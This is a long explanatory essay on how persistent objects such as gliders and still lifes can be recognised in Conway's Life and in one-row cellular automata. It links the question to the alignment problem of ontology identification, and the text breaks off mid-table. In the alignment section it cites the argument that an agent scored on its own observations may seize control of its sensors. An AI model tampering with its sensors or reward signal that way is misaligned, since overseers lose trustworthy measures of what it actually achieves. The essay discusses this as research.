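# Recognizing persistent objects in cellular automata and other toy universes

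## Toy universes and the problem of finding objects in them

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in discrete steps. Each cell is in one of a few states, and at every step the same rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The most famous example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. Its rule is defined only in terms of cells, but people who watch the grid run soon talk instead about gliders, guns and eaters, as objects that can travel, collide, survive or break up.

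Philosophers and complexity researchers treat the problem of finding objects from the rule and the grid alone as a question about emergence, the appearance of large-scale patterns that are not part of the small-scale rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* divides the problem into how to recognise such patterns and what status to give them afterwards. It quotes Miller and Page's version of the first part: "Is there an objective basis for recognizing emergence and complexity?" Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, later took up much the same question. An AI system's model of the world may also consist of parts that match nothing people have names for.

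### The rule and the glider

Life runs on a square grid. Every cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Every other cell is dead at the next step, and all cells update at once.

Five live cells in the right arrangement make a glider. Four steps (players also call them generations) look like this, with live cells as hashes:

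```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours each and survive. Two dead cells, one at the left of the second row and one just below the middle of the row of three, have exactly three live neighbours and become live. The dead cell in the centre has five live neighbours, so it stays dead. The other steps can be checked the same way. In each step two cells die and two become live, so the population stays at five. After two steps the shape is a mirror image of the original across the diagonal,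 one row lower. After four steps it is the original shape again, one cell down and one cell to the right.

No cell is live in all five pictures. The cell in the third row and third column stays live until step 4. The cell above it is live at the start and at the end, but dead at step 3. By step 8 all five of the original cells are dead, but the glider is still there. The glider persists as a recurring arrangement rather than as a particular piece of the grid. An observer sees it recur only by allowing for a shift in position and comparing the right moments.

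People found the glider before anyone had a definition that covered it. According to *Glider*, an article in the Life enthusiasts' encyclopedia LifeWiki, Richard Guy spotted it in 1969 while Conway's group was working out by hand the long history of a five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino. Guy was tracking the debris that split off from the centre. At generation 69 he told the others "there's a piece that's walking!" and did not need to explain what made it a piece.

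### Other inhabitants, and simpler grids

A still life does not change. The simplest is the block, a two-by-two square in which every live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. An oscillator changes and then returns to its first state in the same place. The blinker, three live cells in a row, flips between horizontal and vertical at each step. A spaceship, such as the glider, returns to its first state in a different place. A gun repeats in place like an oscillator but also emits spaceships. Gosper's gun, the classic example, releases a glider every thirty steps. An eater can absorb a glider and recover its own shape. Once a random starting grid has settled, it leaves ash, a scatter of still lifes and oscillators. Gliders are also common in random runs, and LifeWiki ranks them fourth among all objects in Catagolue, an online census of what random starts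 produce.

In Life, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its immediate neighbours, so the effects of a change can spread at most one cell per step. After t steps, they lie within a square of side 2t + 1 centred on the original cell. The growing square, stacked up through time, is called the cell's future light cone, by analogy with relativity. The cell's past light cone contains every earlier cell that could have affected it. To predict a cell's state ten steps ahead, an observer needs to know only the current states of the 441 cells in the 21-by-21 square centred on it. Players write the maximum speed of one cell per step as c. The glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps, travels at c/4.

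Much of the theory was developed on an even simpler system, a single row of two-state cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two nearest neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, each with two possible outcomes, which gives 2⁸ = 256 rules, called the elementary cellular automata. Stephen Wolfram numbered them by listing the eight outcomes, from neighbourhood 111 down to 000, and reading the list as a binary number. In Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now, so the outcomes are 01011010, which is 90 in binary. A run can be drawn on a sheet of paper, one row per step, and the light cone is then a triangle. Wolfram sorted the rules by eye into four classes: those that become uniform, those that settle into simple repetition, those that look random, and a small group, including Rules 54 and 110, in which localised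 structures survive and travel. Matthew Cook later proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation.

### What complete knowledge leaves open

In most sciences, a failure to find the right units can be blamed on poor data. *The Scientific Bottleneck* (2017), an unsigned blog post, uses a thought experiment to argue that the units can be hard to find even when the data are complete. Aliens capture a human spaceship and want to break into its computer. They scan the processor, map every wire and switch, and even simulate the whole thing. They are hardly closer to understanding it, because they still have to notice that only high and low voltages matter, that certain groups of switches form logic gates, and that software is running on top. In the author's view, biology, economics, psychology and AI were all stuck at this point because they lacked theory, not measurements or computing power.

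Life is a better place to test such a claim than living cells or markets, where measurements are incomplete. Its complete rules fit in three sentences, there is no noise, and an experimenter can inspect every cell at every step. The experimenter can also change a few cells at one moment, run the same rule onward and compare the result with the unaltered run. If a procedure with all of this available cannot pick out a glider, the fault lies in the procedure or in the concept of an object it relies on.

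The blogger was perhaps too quick to dismiss limited computing power as a possible excuse. Life can emulate a universal computer, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. If a definition of "object" depends on a pattern's whole future, an observer may therefore have no better way to apply it than to run the grid and wait.

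Finding objects also requires deciding what would count as success. Joshua Epstein describes the general situation as "macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge", and surprise depends on the observer. Scanning a run for patterns requires some idea of what to look for. In practice, everybody checks a method against the gliders and blocks that people have already named. This is a reasonable test, but it makes cheating easy, because a program that stores a picture of a glider will find gliders without explaining why those five cells are worth singling out.

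### Diamonds without carbon atoms

Alignment researchers met the same difficulty, but they started with a human concept and looked for what it refers to inside a model with a different ontology, meaning the set of basic things the model uses to represent the world. They call this problem ontology identification.

The standard example is an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The tutorial *Ontology identification* uses diamond because it seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, whereas human happiness would raise many other disputes. A programmer who wants to write the goal down still faces two obstacles. First, the agent's model is made of ones and zeros, with no label on the part that represents carbon, and that part may move whenever the agent reorganises its model. Second, nobody knows for certain what carbon atoms ultimately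 are. Arbital's companion page, *Ontology identification problem*, calls this second obstacle "unknown substrate".

The tutorial illustrates the problem of an unknown substrate with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they restrict it to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Carbon is object type 6, and the agent's goal is to increase the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6, which represent diamond. In the real universe, carbon atoms are not basic, and the agent eventually sees results of nuclear and quantum experiments that none of its hypotheses explains directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits is probably a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer, itself made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's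 camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in that imaginary outer universe, with unpredictable effects on ours.

The common-sense repair is to let "carbon" now mean a nucleus with six protons. That works for the common form, which has six protons and six neutrons, but the new physics also includes carbon-14, which has six protons and eight neutrons. The old concept doesn't settle whether a diamond of carbon-14 counts, because it predates any knowledge of neutrons. The tutorial compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which also depends on which of the newly visible parts one cares about.

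The problem is older than the diamond example. Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence first treated it at length in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He wrote that an agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. His example was an agent that must hold a region of space at a fixed temperature. The agent defines temperature by the motion of atoms, then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental.

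De Blanc also proposed a method for translating a goal from an old model to a new one when both have a finite list of hidden states. In each model, a matrix T gives the probability of passing from any state to any other for each action, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. The method looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that does the same in the other direction. With good maps, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there, and translating the prediction back gives nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new model. This means ψT₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action, and A₀φ close to A₁, and the same should hold with the models and maps exchanged. De Blanc added up the mismatches using Kullback–Leibler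 divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and had a program search for the pair of maps with the smallest total. Composing the old goal with φ then gives a goal in the new model.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten searches, φ matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old interior squares, so the goal moved to the right-hand end of the longer corridor. This is the intuitive answer, but the test was easy because the agent can see when it is at either end, which makes the goal square identifiable in both models. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it was not tractable for large models.

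The idea spread through the same institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, included ontology identification in a short list of technical problems. They argued that an agent's score should depend on what happens in the world, since an agent scored on its own observations may seize control of its sensors. But if a program represents the world's history and the goal is about atoms, they asked, "how can the ontology of the goals be identified in the world model?" They also asked which kinds of world model allow this at all. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a longer treatment by Nate Soares, on agents that must learn about and act in a universe that contains them.

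Life poses the diamond problem with one obstacle removed, since its substrate is known for certain and will never change. The other obstacle is that the model consists of ones and zeros, and someone still has to say where in it the glider is. De Blanc's method does not help much. A ten-by-ten patch of Life has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, too many to match one by one. The method also requires both models at the start, whereas in Life we have only the fine-grained one and must discover the description in terms of gliders.

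### How Life became a test bed

Three weeks after the post about the aliens, the same blog applied the question to Life. *Detecting Intelligence with an Unknown Objective* (2017) supposes that someone runs an enormous simulation from a random start, and asks "What function can I run on the output" to detect adaptive systems, meaning parts of the grid that learn from their surroundings and use what they learn to pursue some objective. This is difficult because the observer knows neither the objective nor what defines the "system".

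The post dealt with the objective. A driver taking the shortest route across a town tends to head towards the centre and then away from it, so an observer can tell such drivers from aimless ones without knowing their destinations. The blogger extended this idea to resources such as money, energy and time, which are useful for almost any purpose, so almost any capable system will gather them. In Life, the blogger therefore suggested looking for anomalies that are scarce, that persist, and that grow and shrink as the system acquires and uses them. A glider fails the last test, as it should, because its population is always five cells. But the beacon, a small oscillator that alternates between eight live cells and six, appears to pass all three, though nobody would say that it learns. The blogger offered the criteria only as a starting point. Later posts were to address the other difficulty,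 what defines the system, which is more basic because we must say which cells belong to a thing before we can ask whether it gathers resources.

*Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (Altair, 2022) lists six examples of alignment work set in Life. Wainwright and Eckersley built safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning in 2019. The three entries from 2021 are Flint on agency, Garrabrant on a mathematical framework called finite factored sets, and Krakovna and Kumar on concepts of optimization. The two from 2022 are Christiano's proposal about finding gliders and an aside by John Wentworth. Only some of these are about recognising objects. Most used Life because it was a convenient world, and Altair's reasons for its popularity explain why: it is deterministic and discrete, its rule is simple, it has space and a speed limit, it can compute anything, and any agent in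 it is part of the world it acts on. Altair also thought Life was unlike our universe in ways that matter for objects. It has no obvious conservation laws, things vanish, and most collisions destroy both objects.

Wentworth had been working on natural abstractions, high-level summaries of the world that he hypothesized very different learners would all arrive at. Life is about the most transparent world available for testing this, but Wentworth (2022) mentioned in *The Plan 2022 Update* that he and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate such abstractions in it, "which basically did not work". In the same post, he observed that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had all converged on roughly the same problem by early 2022, which he was content to call abstraction or ontology identification.

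A commenter on Altair's post proposed a side project using Lenia, a relative of Life whose cells take a continuous range of values. Other researchers had already produced sturdy, creature-like patterns in Lenia. The commenter asked whether one could devise "a measure of abstraction that can automatically identify these" creatures, and whether searching for grids that score high on it would then turn up things people recognise as individuals. This specification is hard to improve on because it rules out a program that has a picture of the creature stored in its memory.

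### Five test cases

Proposed definitions of an object tend to agree on easy examples. Five small situations in Life are enough to pull them apart.

A lone glider on an empty grid keeps none of its cells as it moves, so a method for finding it has to follow an arrangement across changing cells. The method also has to decide whether the glider's four phases are one object or four objects that alternate. Its boundary must include more than the five live cells, because the dead cells among them matter as much. If the centre cell of the first picture were alive, for example, the next step would be different. But if dead cells belong to the glider, it is not obvious where to stop including them.

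Two touching still lifes raise the question of how many things there are. Compare these patterns, neither of which ever changes:

```
two blocks        aircraft carrier
# # . # #         # # . .
# # . # #         # . . #
                  . . # #
```

Each pattern consists of two clumps of live cells close enough to share dead neighbours. On the left, either block would stay unchanged without the other. On the right, removing either clump turns the other's three cells into a block at the next step. Most people would count two objects on the left and one on the right. But an observer could watch both patterns for a million steps without seeing this difference, because neither pattern changes. Counting clumps would wrongly split the carrier into two objects, while treating whatever stays together as one object would wrongly merge the blocks.

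The gliders in a gun's stream are hard to tell apart because they follow one another along a diagonal and differ only in position and phase. With a gun of period thirty, each glider is two steps out of phase with the next, so neighbours in the line are mirror images at any moment. After thirty steps, each glider has moved seven and a half cells along both axes and stands where the one ahead of it stood. Snapshots taken thirty steps apart are identical along the established part of the stream, so that stretch of grid meets the plain definition of an oscillator, fixed in place. What justifies saying that many things moved, rather than that one thing stayed where it was? A method may also recognise the kind "glider" but have no way to refer to the third one in the line. One commenter under Altair's post suggested that all electrons are identical for the same reason that all gliders are.

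Methods that look for stability can mistake a patch of empty space for an object. Dead cells with no live neighbours stay dead, so the patch persists better than any glider and is easier to predict. It even meets the test used to recognize a glider, that the same pattern is present one cell further along the diagonal four steps later, because that pattern is present throughout the surrounding empty space. A criterion based on persistence or predictability therefore needs a further condition that excludes empty space but not the block, which is just as motionless.

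Last, a glider runs into debris and loses its shape for a few steps, and then a glider comes out. Is it the same one? Under exact matching, the first glider ended and a second began. But an eater also loses its shape while it absorbs a glider, and Life players say without hesitation that the eater survived. If identity depends instead on an unbroken chain of causes, the original glider may have survived, but so may the debris, since both fed into the same tangle of cells. Collisions between two gliders are also a problem for this causal criterion. LifeWiki describes two such collisions, known as kickback reactions, in which two gliders go in and one comes out, and the rule does not determine which of the two, if either, it is.

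## Matching patterns against a catalogue, and what makes a match an object

Life enthusiasts have working definitions of an object, which a program called apgsearch (short for Ash Pattern Generator) applies. It runs random starting grids and examines all the objects they produce, according to Catagolue's *apgsearch*. Volunteers send the results to Catagolue, a census that Adam Goucher started in 2015. LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Snippet* reports that by 2 June 2026 they had run at least 587 trillion starting grids and counted 7.3 quadrillion objects, about twelve per grid, of 553,848 types.

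### How the census names an object

Each start is a 16-by-16 square of random cells, about half of them live, on an otherwise empty and unbounded grid. The 256 cells come from SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. LifeWiki's *Natural* counts an object as naturally occurring if it has appeared at least once in the ash of such a start. As of November 2023, Gosper's gun had not appeared in any.

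A census program has to notice when a pattern has begun to repeat. The computer scientist David Eppstein describes one method in *Life Search Programs*, a catalogue of such software. The program runs two copies of the pattern, one at twice the speed of the other, until both are in the same state. This test fails if gliders fly away, because the whole grid then never returns to an earlier state. Apgsearch has routines that recognise and erase gliders.

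The program then separates the ash into objects and gives each one a code. The glider's code, which appears in LifeWiki's *List of integer constructions*, is xq4_153. The letters xq mean a spaceship and the 4 is its period. Each character after the underscore stands for a column of up to five cells, which count 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 from the top:

```
1 5 3
# # #
. . #
. # .
```

The 5 in the middle, for example, is 1 + 4, so the first and third cells of that column are live. This is only one of the many forms a glider can take. According to LifeWiki's *apgcode*, the program writes the code for every phase of the object in all eight rotations and reflections, keeps the shortest, and breaks ties alphabetically. Gliders therefore get the same code whatever their position, phase or direction. Displacement affects only whether the prefix is xq or, for an oscillator, xp.

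Apart from its special glider routines, apgsearch doesn't need a stored picture of each object, because it can compute a code for an object that nobody has seen before. It can't fully identify everything this way. It labels oscillators with very long periods PATHOLOGICAL and uses rough heuristics to label patterns that grow chaotically. A code is also ambiguous unless the reader knows which cellular automaton rule was used. For example, xp2_2a54 stands for at least three different oscillators, depending on the rule.

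The census avoids several of the five test cases. It starts from live cells, so the case of a patch of empty space never arises. It covers only what remains at the end, so there is no need to determine whether a glider that came out of a collision is the one that went in. It does have to handle still lifes that touch each other, which are common in ash.

### One still life or two

An island is a group of live cells connected orthogonally or diagonally. *Still lifes* (Nivasch, 2001) gives a simple test for patterns with several islands. If the islands can be split into two groups, each stable without the other, the pattern is a pseudo still life. Otherwise it is a single object, which players call a strict still life. Life Lexicon, a glossary of the game, explains that without this distinction any two blocks would count as a still life, however far apart, and there would be infinitely many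 still lifes with eight live cells.

The test gives the intuitive answer for both patterns in the first section. The two touching blocks are a pseudo still life, and the aircraft carrier is a strict one.

LifeWiki's *Still life* adds the condition that a pattern is a pseudo still life only if removing one part would change why some dead cell stays dead, from having too many live neighbours to having too few. The touching blocks meet this condition. Each of the two dead cells between them has four live neighbours, two from each block, which is too many. With one block removed, each would have two, which is too few. If the parts share dead neighbours that have too few live neighbours in either case, the pattern is a quasi still life. If the parts do not interact at all, it is a constellation. Two blocks can form any of the three, depending on how close they are to affecting each other.

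Nivasch credits Matthew Cook with pointing out in 1998 that a stable pattern may split into three stable sets but not two, or into four but not two or three. This happens because two parts that are each stable alone may be unstable together. A dead cell between them comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, unless a third part supplies a fourth. No pattern needs more than four sets. This follows from the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that bordering countries differ, because the parts of a still life behave roughly like the countries. Nivasch found a 32-cell pattern that needs three sets and a 34-cell pattern that needs four.

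Under the two-group test, both of Nivasch's patterns would count as single objects. Players count them as pseudo still lifes anyway, and Life Lexicon's *Quad pseudo* describes this as a convention. A more serious difficulty arises with just 19 live cells. In *Hacking apgsearch*, PK22 reposted a modified early version of the program along with its notes. According to those notes, the program correctly separates every pseudo still life of up to 18 cells, and no program could go further because one 19-cell pattern can be divided into stable pieces in two different ways. The rule and the test both count this pattern as more than one object, but they do not determine which objects it contains.

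Such questions arise for many patterns. LifeWiki lists one pseudo still life and nine strict ones with eight live cells, but the number of pseudo still lifes grows faster as cells are added. They are the majority from 31 cells onward, with about 2.36 billion pseudo and 2.30 billion strict still lifes at 31 cells.

LifeWiki reports that a computer can decide whether a pattern is strict or pseudo in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the pattern's size. The method comes from Cook's *Still Life Theory* (2003). It turns the pattern into a network like a railway, where the tracks at each junction form two groups and a train that arrives by one group must leave by the other. The pattern splits into two smaller still lifes exactly when a train can make a round trip. The computer keeps deleting any track whose loss would cut the network in two and any junction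 whose tracks all belong to one group. If anything is left at the end, a round trip exists. The method only tests for a split into two, so it does not by itself detect patterns that need three or four sets.

### When separation is too slow

The number of random starts to process is a bigger problem than the difficulty of processing each one. Apgsearch gets through about 7,200 per second on one processor core, so a hundred billion would take that core more than five months. *Natural* describes one workaround, in which contributors with graphics processors use them for a quick first pass and repeat a run on the ordinary processor only if something interesting seems to have happened.

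*Quickly Detecting Cool Still Lifes* (2025), a programmer's blog post, goes further and skips separation. The aim was to pick out rare still lifes, without specifying them in advance, from searches that may test hundreds of billions of configurations. Counting live cells does not work, because a typical run leaves a lot of ordinary debris. At this scale, false alarms are much worse than missed objects because they bury the results in junk.

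The programmer reasoned that rare still lifes are often dense. The program inflates the debris by turning on the dead cells next to each live cell, which fills small holes. It then deflates the result by rather more than it added, so only fairly solid patterns survive. The programmer tested this on the 10,000 most common still lifes, counting those with at least 18 live cells as interesting and requiring the program to reject all those with ten or fewer. The first version classified 7,223 correctly but raised unacceptable false alarms. A more cautious version classified 6,017 correctly without them. Adding a check for five live cells in a straight line raised the figure to 7,337, but required a special exception for the fourteener, a common still life that contains such a line.

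The heuristic later helped find many hundreds of new ways to build objects by colliding gliders. But it only checks whether there is something chunky on the grid, which is a much easier problem, and it cannot tell how many things there are. The programmer admits that the thresholds of 18 and ten cells were somewhat arbitrary.

### Finding spaceships from a definition

The program gfind, which Eppstein describes in *Searching for Spaceships*, uses only the definition of a spaceship to find them, without a catalogue. The user chooses the number of steps p after which the ship should repeat and the distance k it should travel in that time, and the program looks for any pattern that fits.

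For a ship moving straight down, Eppstein imagines the grid sliding upwards by k/p of a cell at each step, so that the ship stays where it is. When k and p have no common factor, every row of every phase then has its own height, and the rows of all the phases form a single sequence, r[1], r[2], r[3] and so on. Rows p places apart in this sequence are neighbours in the same phase. The Life rule therefore becomes a condition on four rows:

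r[i − p + k] = evolve(r[i − 2p], r[i − p], r[i])

Here "evolve" means applying the rule to three adjacent rows to get the next state of the middle one. The program starts with 2p empty rows and adds one row at a time, keeping only choices that satisfy the condition. If it reaches another 2p empty rows, it has found a spaceship, and taking every p-th row of the sequence gives a picture of it.

The method found the "weekender", which moves two cells every seven steps. Eppstein assumed that the ship was symmetrical, so the search was nine cells wide. It had to keep track of 14 rows, which gives 2¹²⁶ possible states, most of them unreachable from the empty start. The program also found spaceships in thousands of other cellular automata that nobody had named or catalogued. This is good evidence that "recurs in a different place" captures something about spaceships in general, not just the ones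 Life players know.

The definition still does not specify what counts as one spaceship. Eppstein notes that a solution to the equation may be a spaceship or a sequence of spaceships, and two identical ships flying side by side would also satisfy it. The empty rows at both ends mark the solution's outer boundary, but the definition does not specify any boundaries inside it. Gfind also searches for patterns that could exist, and would not locate the spaceships in a given run.

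### Dennett's real patterns

These programs don't explain why a recurring arrangement of cells should count as an object. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered an answer in *Real Patterns* (1991), with Life as one of the main examples. By his criterion, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data uses the pattern and is shorter than the bit map, which records every cell. The description may list exceptions, and nobody needs to have thought of it.

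A glider crossing an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 cells moves about 80 cells along the diagonal in 320 frames. Recording the grid as a bit map takes 10,000 bits per frame. Row and column numbers take seven bits each, so listing the five live cells takes 70 bits per frame. An observer who recognises gliders can store four pictures of one, each four cells by four, in 64 bits. Each frame then needs only a place (14 bits) and a choice of picture (two bits). An observer who has also noticed how gliders move needs only the pictures, a starting place and a direction (four bits) for the whole record.

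| Description of the 320 frames | Total bits | Bits per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Bit map | 3,200,000 | 10,000 |
| Five live cells, listed in every frame | 22,400 | 70 |
| Glider pictures, then place and phase in every frame | 5,184 | about 16 |
| Glider pictures, starting place and direction | 82 | about 0.26 |
| The Life rule and the five starting cells | 88 | about 0.28 |

The glider easily meets the criterion, but the last row is awkward. The rule has 18 entries, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, so it takes 18 bits. Together with the five starting cells, it generates the whole record in about as many bits as the best glider description, without mentioning a glider. Dennett can accept this, since the criterion only requires a description to be shorter than the bit map. But for an observer who already knows the rule, gliders add speed rather than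 brevity. Getting the last frame from the rule requires computing every frame before it, whereas the glider description needs only a division by four and an addition. Dennett emphasized shortcuts of this kind, which allow quick predictions at the risk of being wrong when something gets in the glider's way.

### Steinhart's construction

In *Ontology in the Game of Life*, Steinhart (2012) asked what sort of thing a glider would be, without defending or attacking the claim that gliders exist. The paper constructs a glider from sets, in seven attempts.

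The first attempt to define a glider is a region of five cells in the shape of a glider, but dead cells can have that shape too. The second is five live cells in that shape at one moment, but a glider lasts longer than a moment. The third is a numbered sequence of such arrangements, A, B, C and so on, but Steinhart objects that the order then comes from the numbers and not from the glider. The fourth is a chain of pairs, (A, B), (B, C), (C, D), which needs no numbers because each pair starts with the arrangement that ended the previous one. However, A and B could still be anywhere in space and time. The fifth attempt requires the two members of each pair to come from consecutive moments, and the sixth requires the Life rule to turn the first into the second. The seventh also requires the shapes to repeat in a cycle, and Steinhart calls the result a machine.

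In this construction, a shape is the set of all arrangements that match after sliding without turning. The glider cycles through four shapes, and the block's cycle has only one. Because turning is not allowed, gliders heading in different directions belong to different cycles, whereas the census gives them the same code. Steinhart's formal condition for one shape to lead to another also requires that no other shape produce the second. This would disqualify the block, since three live cells in an L also turn into one. The construction needs only the first shape to produce the second.

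The glider is a set built from sets of sets of cells, many levels above the cells themselves. This gives a precise meaning to the common remark that gliders exist on a higher level. It doesn't help anyone find gliders faster, but it makes explicit how much we assume when we call something a glider.

### Where one object ends

Under Steinhart's definition, the damaged glider has ended, and whatever emerges later is a new one. A machine is in a universe only if all its live cells are live there at the right times. Once debris changes what happens to the glider's five cells, the grid no longer contains the shapes that the rule would have produced from them alone. Dennett's criterion allows more than one answer. An observer could describe one glider with a few bad frames, or two gliders with a mess in between, and either description would be more compact than the bit map.

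Counting is a problem for both accounts. Each of two touching blocks is a machine, and so is the pair, since it also has a shape that repeats. The same is true of two blocks a million cells apart, a problem that led Life players to define strict still lifes. Gliders heading the same way stay the same distance apart, so any selection of them has a repeating cycle of shapes, and a stream of ten contains 1,023 machines. Steinhart could borrow the census's test and require that no part of a machine be able to persist without the rest. This would remove the extra machines, though the 19-cell still life would remain ambiguous.

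Dennett's criterion also allows both "two blocks" and "one double block" as real patterns. Choosing the shorter description wrongly favours the double block on the 100-by-100 grid. Describing two blocks takes 32 bits, four for a picture of a block and 28 for the two positions. Describing one double block takes 24 bits, ten for a picture of the pair and 14 for its position. The criterion even counts empty space as a real pattern, by a wider margin than any glider, because "all dead" is about as short as a description can be. Steinhart excludes empty space by building machines only from live cells, but this also leaves out the dead cells that a glider needs around it.

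A more general objection to Dennett is that the length of a description depends on the language. The figures in the table assume an observer who names cells by row and column. Another observer might see the same grid with its 10,000 cells shuffled into a fixed, random arrangement. To that observer, the glider is five scattered cells that jump about, and moving "one cell down and to the right" has no simple meaning. And if a language may contain any word at all, it could have a single word for the entire record.

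The usual reply, from algorithmic complexity theory, is to count the dictionary's length as part of the description. Any general-purpose language can express a translation from any other, so the shortest descriptions in the two differ by at most the length of the translation, however long the record is. A table that undoes the shuffle takes about 118,000 bits. Even with those added, the glider description is far shorter than the bit map, which takes 3.2 million bits.

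I think the reply works against the bit map and is much weaker against other rivals.

The shuffled observer can also list the five live cells in each frame using 70 bits, and the table would save bits over that list only after about 1,700 frames. The glider crosses the grid in fewer than 400. For the two blocks, the descriptions differ by only eight bits, and almost any translation would take more than that. Two observers with different languages could therefore count the blocks differently without either making a mistake. Dennett accepted that two people may see different patterns in the same data and both be right.

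## Finding objects as departures from a predictable background

Dennett's observers can disagree about what a run contains because they bring their own languages for describing it. Another family of methods derives that language from the run itself. A program first works out what most of the grid is doing, then treats anything that departs from this background as a candidate object, so nobody has to supply a catalogue or a picture of a glider.

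Researchers developed these methods mainly on one-row automata, and Rule 54 became a favourite example. In Rule 54, a cell changes state if at least one of its two neighbours is live, and otherwise stays as it is. A random row soon organises itself into stretches of a repeating pattern, with a few disturbances between them. Here is one of the disturbances, with time running down the page:

```
step 0   . . . # . . . # . # # # . # # # . # # #
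step 1   # . # # # . # # # . . . # . . . # . . .
step 2   . # . . . # . . . # . # # # . # # # . #
step 3   # # # . # # # . # # # . . . # . . . # .
step 4   . . . # . . . # . . . # . # # # . # # #
```

In the first row, every fourth cell is live on the left, and every fourth cell is dead on the right. Each pattern turns into the other at the next step. The boundary between them is a glider, which moves one cell to the right per step. It is hard to see because it is only a mismatch between two stretches of the same background.

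### Regular domains and particles

In the early 1990s, James Crutchfield and James Hanson worked out how to describe such backgrounds exactly. They defined a domain as a set of rows that the rule turns back into the same set after some number of steps. Shifting all the rows by some number of cells must also leave the set unchanged. A domain is regular if a finite-state machine, reading one cell at a time, can recognise its rows. For the sparse pattern in Rule 54, the machine has four states in a loop, which match the repeating sequence dead, dead, dead, live. Recognising the dense pattern takes another four states.

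A program can find domains by guessing and checking. It lists small machines in order of size and, for each one, computes a new machine that describes every row the rule can produce from the rows the first machine describes. If repeating this computation a few times gives the original machine again, and that machine's states form a single connected set, then it describes a domain. The test is exact, even though it covers infinitely many rows.

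The program then builds a filter, another machine that scans each row and marks the places where the background breaks. The idea is easy to try by hand on Rule 54, whose background contains only eight different strings of four neighbouring cells. Each row of the run above contains exactly one string that is not among the eight. This string is dead-live-dead-live at even steps and live-live-dead-dead at odd ones, and it moves one cell to the right at each step.

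Hanson and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics of Cellular Automata*, used such a filter to identify the four main particles of Rule 54. A particle is a localised break in the background. The glider above is called gamma-plus, and gamma-minus is its mirror image. The other two, alpha and beta, stay in place and repeat every four steps. When two gliders meet head-on, they form a beta. Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata* (2001), later proved a limit on how many different products such collisions can have. The limit depends on how much information the particles store.

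*Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2018) describes several limits of this approach. The program needs to know the rule, and the calculation becomes extremely hard beyond one dimension. A filter that reads from left to right marks only about half of a particle's width. In Rule 18, it can also make a particle appear to grow faster than any influence can travel. This happens because a particle there is a pair of live cells with an even number of dead cells between them, and this number can jump to any size in one step.

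### Local causal states

Rupe and Crutchfield's alternative needs only a recorded run. It builds in the speed limit by describing each cell through its light cones. The procedure is close to an earlier one in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005).

First, the program records the past and future light cones of every cell at every step, out to a chosen depth. In Rupe and Crutchfield's version, a past cone of depth three contains the cell itself, three cells from one step earlier, five from two steps earlier and seven from three steps earlier. For each past, the program counts how often each future followed it. The same past is usually followed by different futures, even under a deterministic rule, because cells outside the past cone also affect the future cone.

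Next, the program merges pasts that predict the same thing. Shalizi and colleagues' program takes the pasts in random order and compares each one's distribution of futures with those of the classes it has already formed. If a chi-squared test at the 5% level finds no significant difference, the past joins the first class that matches. Otherwise it starts a new class. With unlimited data, two pasts would share a class exactly when

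P(future cone | first past) = P(future cone | second past)

These classes are the local causal states. They keep all the information in the past cone about the future cone, and no coarser set of classes does. Finally, the program labels each cell with its class.

Merging matters most when the background looks random, as it does in Rule 18. At each step, every other cell has to be dead and the rest may be live or dead. At the next step, the two kinds of position swap. Although the picture never repeats, the two labels, one for cells that have to be dead and one for cells that could be either, form a checkerboard.

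In Rule 54, the program gave the background eight labels. They correspond exactly to the eight states of the machines in the older method, although the program had no access to the rule.

Rupe and Crutchfield define a domain as a region where the labels repeat in both space and time. An object, or "coherent structure", is a connected region of other labels with background on either side. It persists if the next row also contains such a region, close enough for a signal from the first to have reached it. The formula they give is stricter than this. It requires every cell of the old region to lie within one cell of every cell of the new one, which their own large alpha particle could not satisfy. They tried the method on four rules:

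| Rule | Cone depth (past, future) | Background | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
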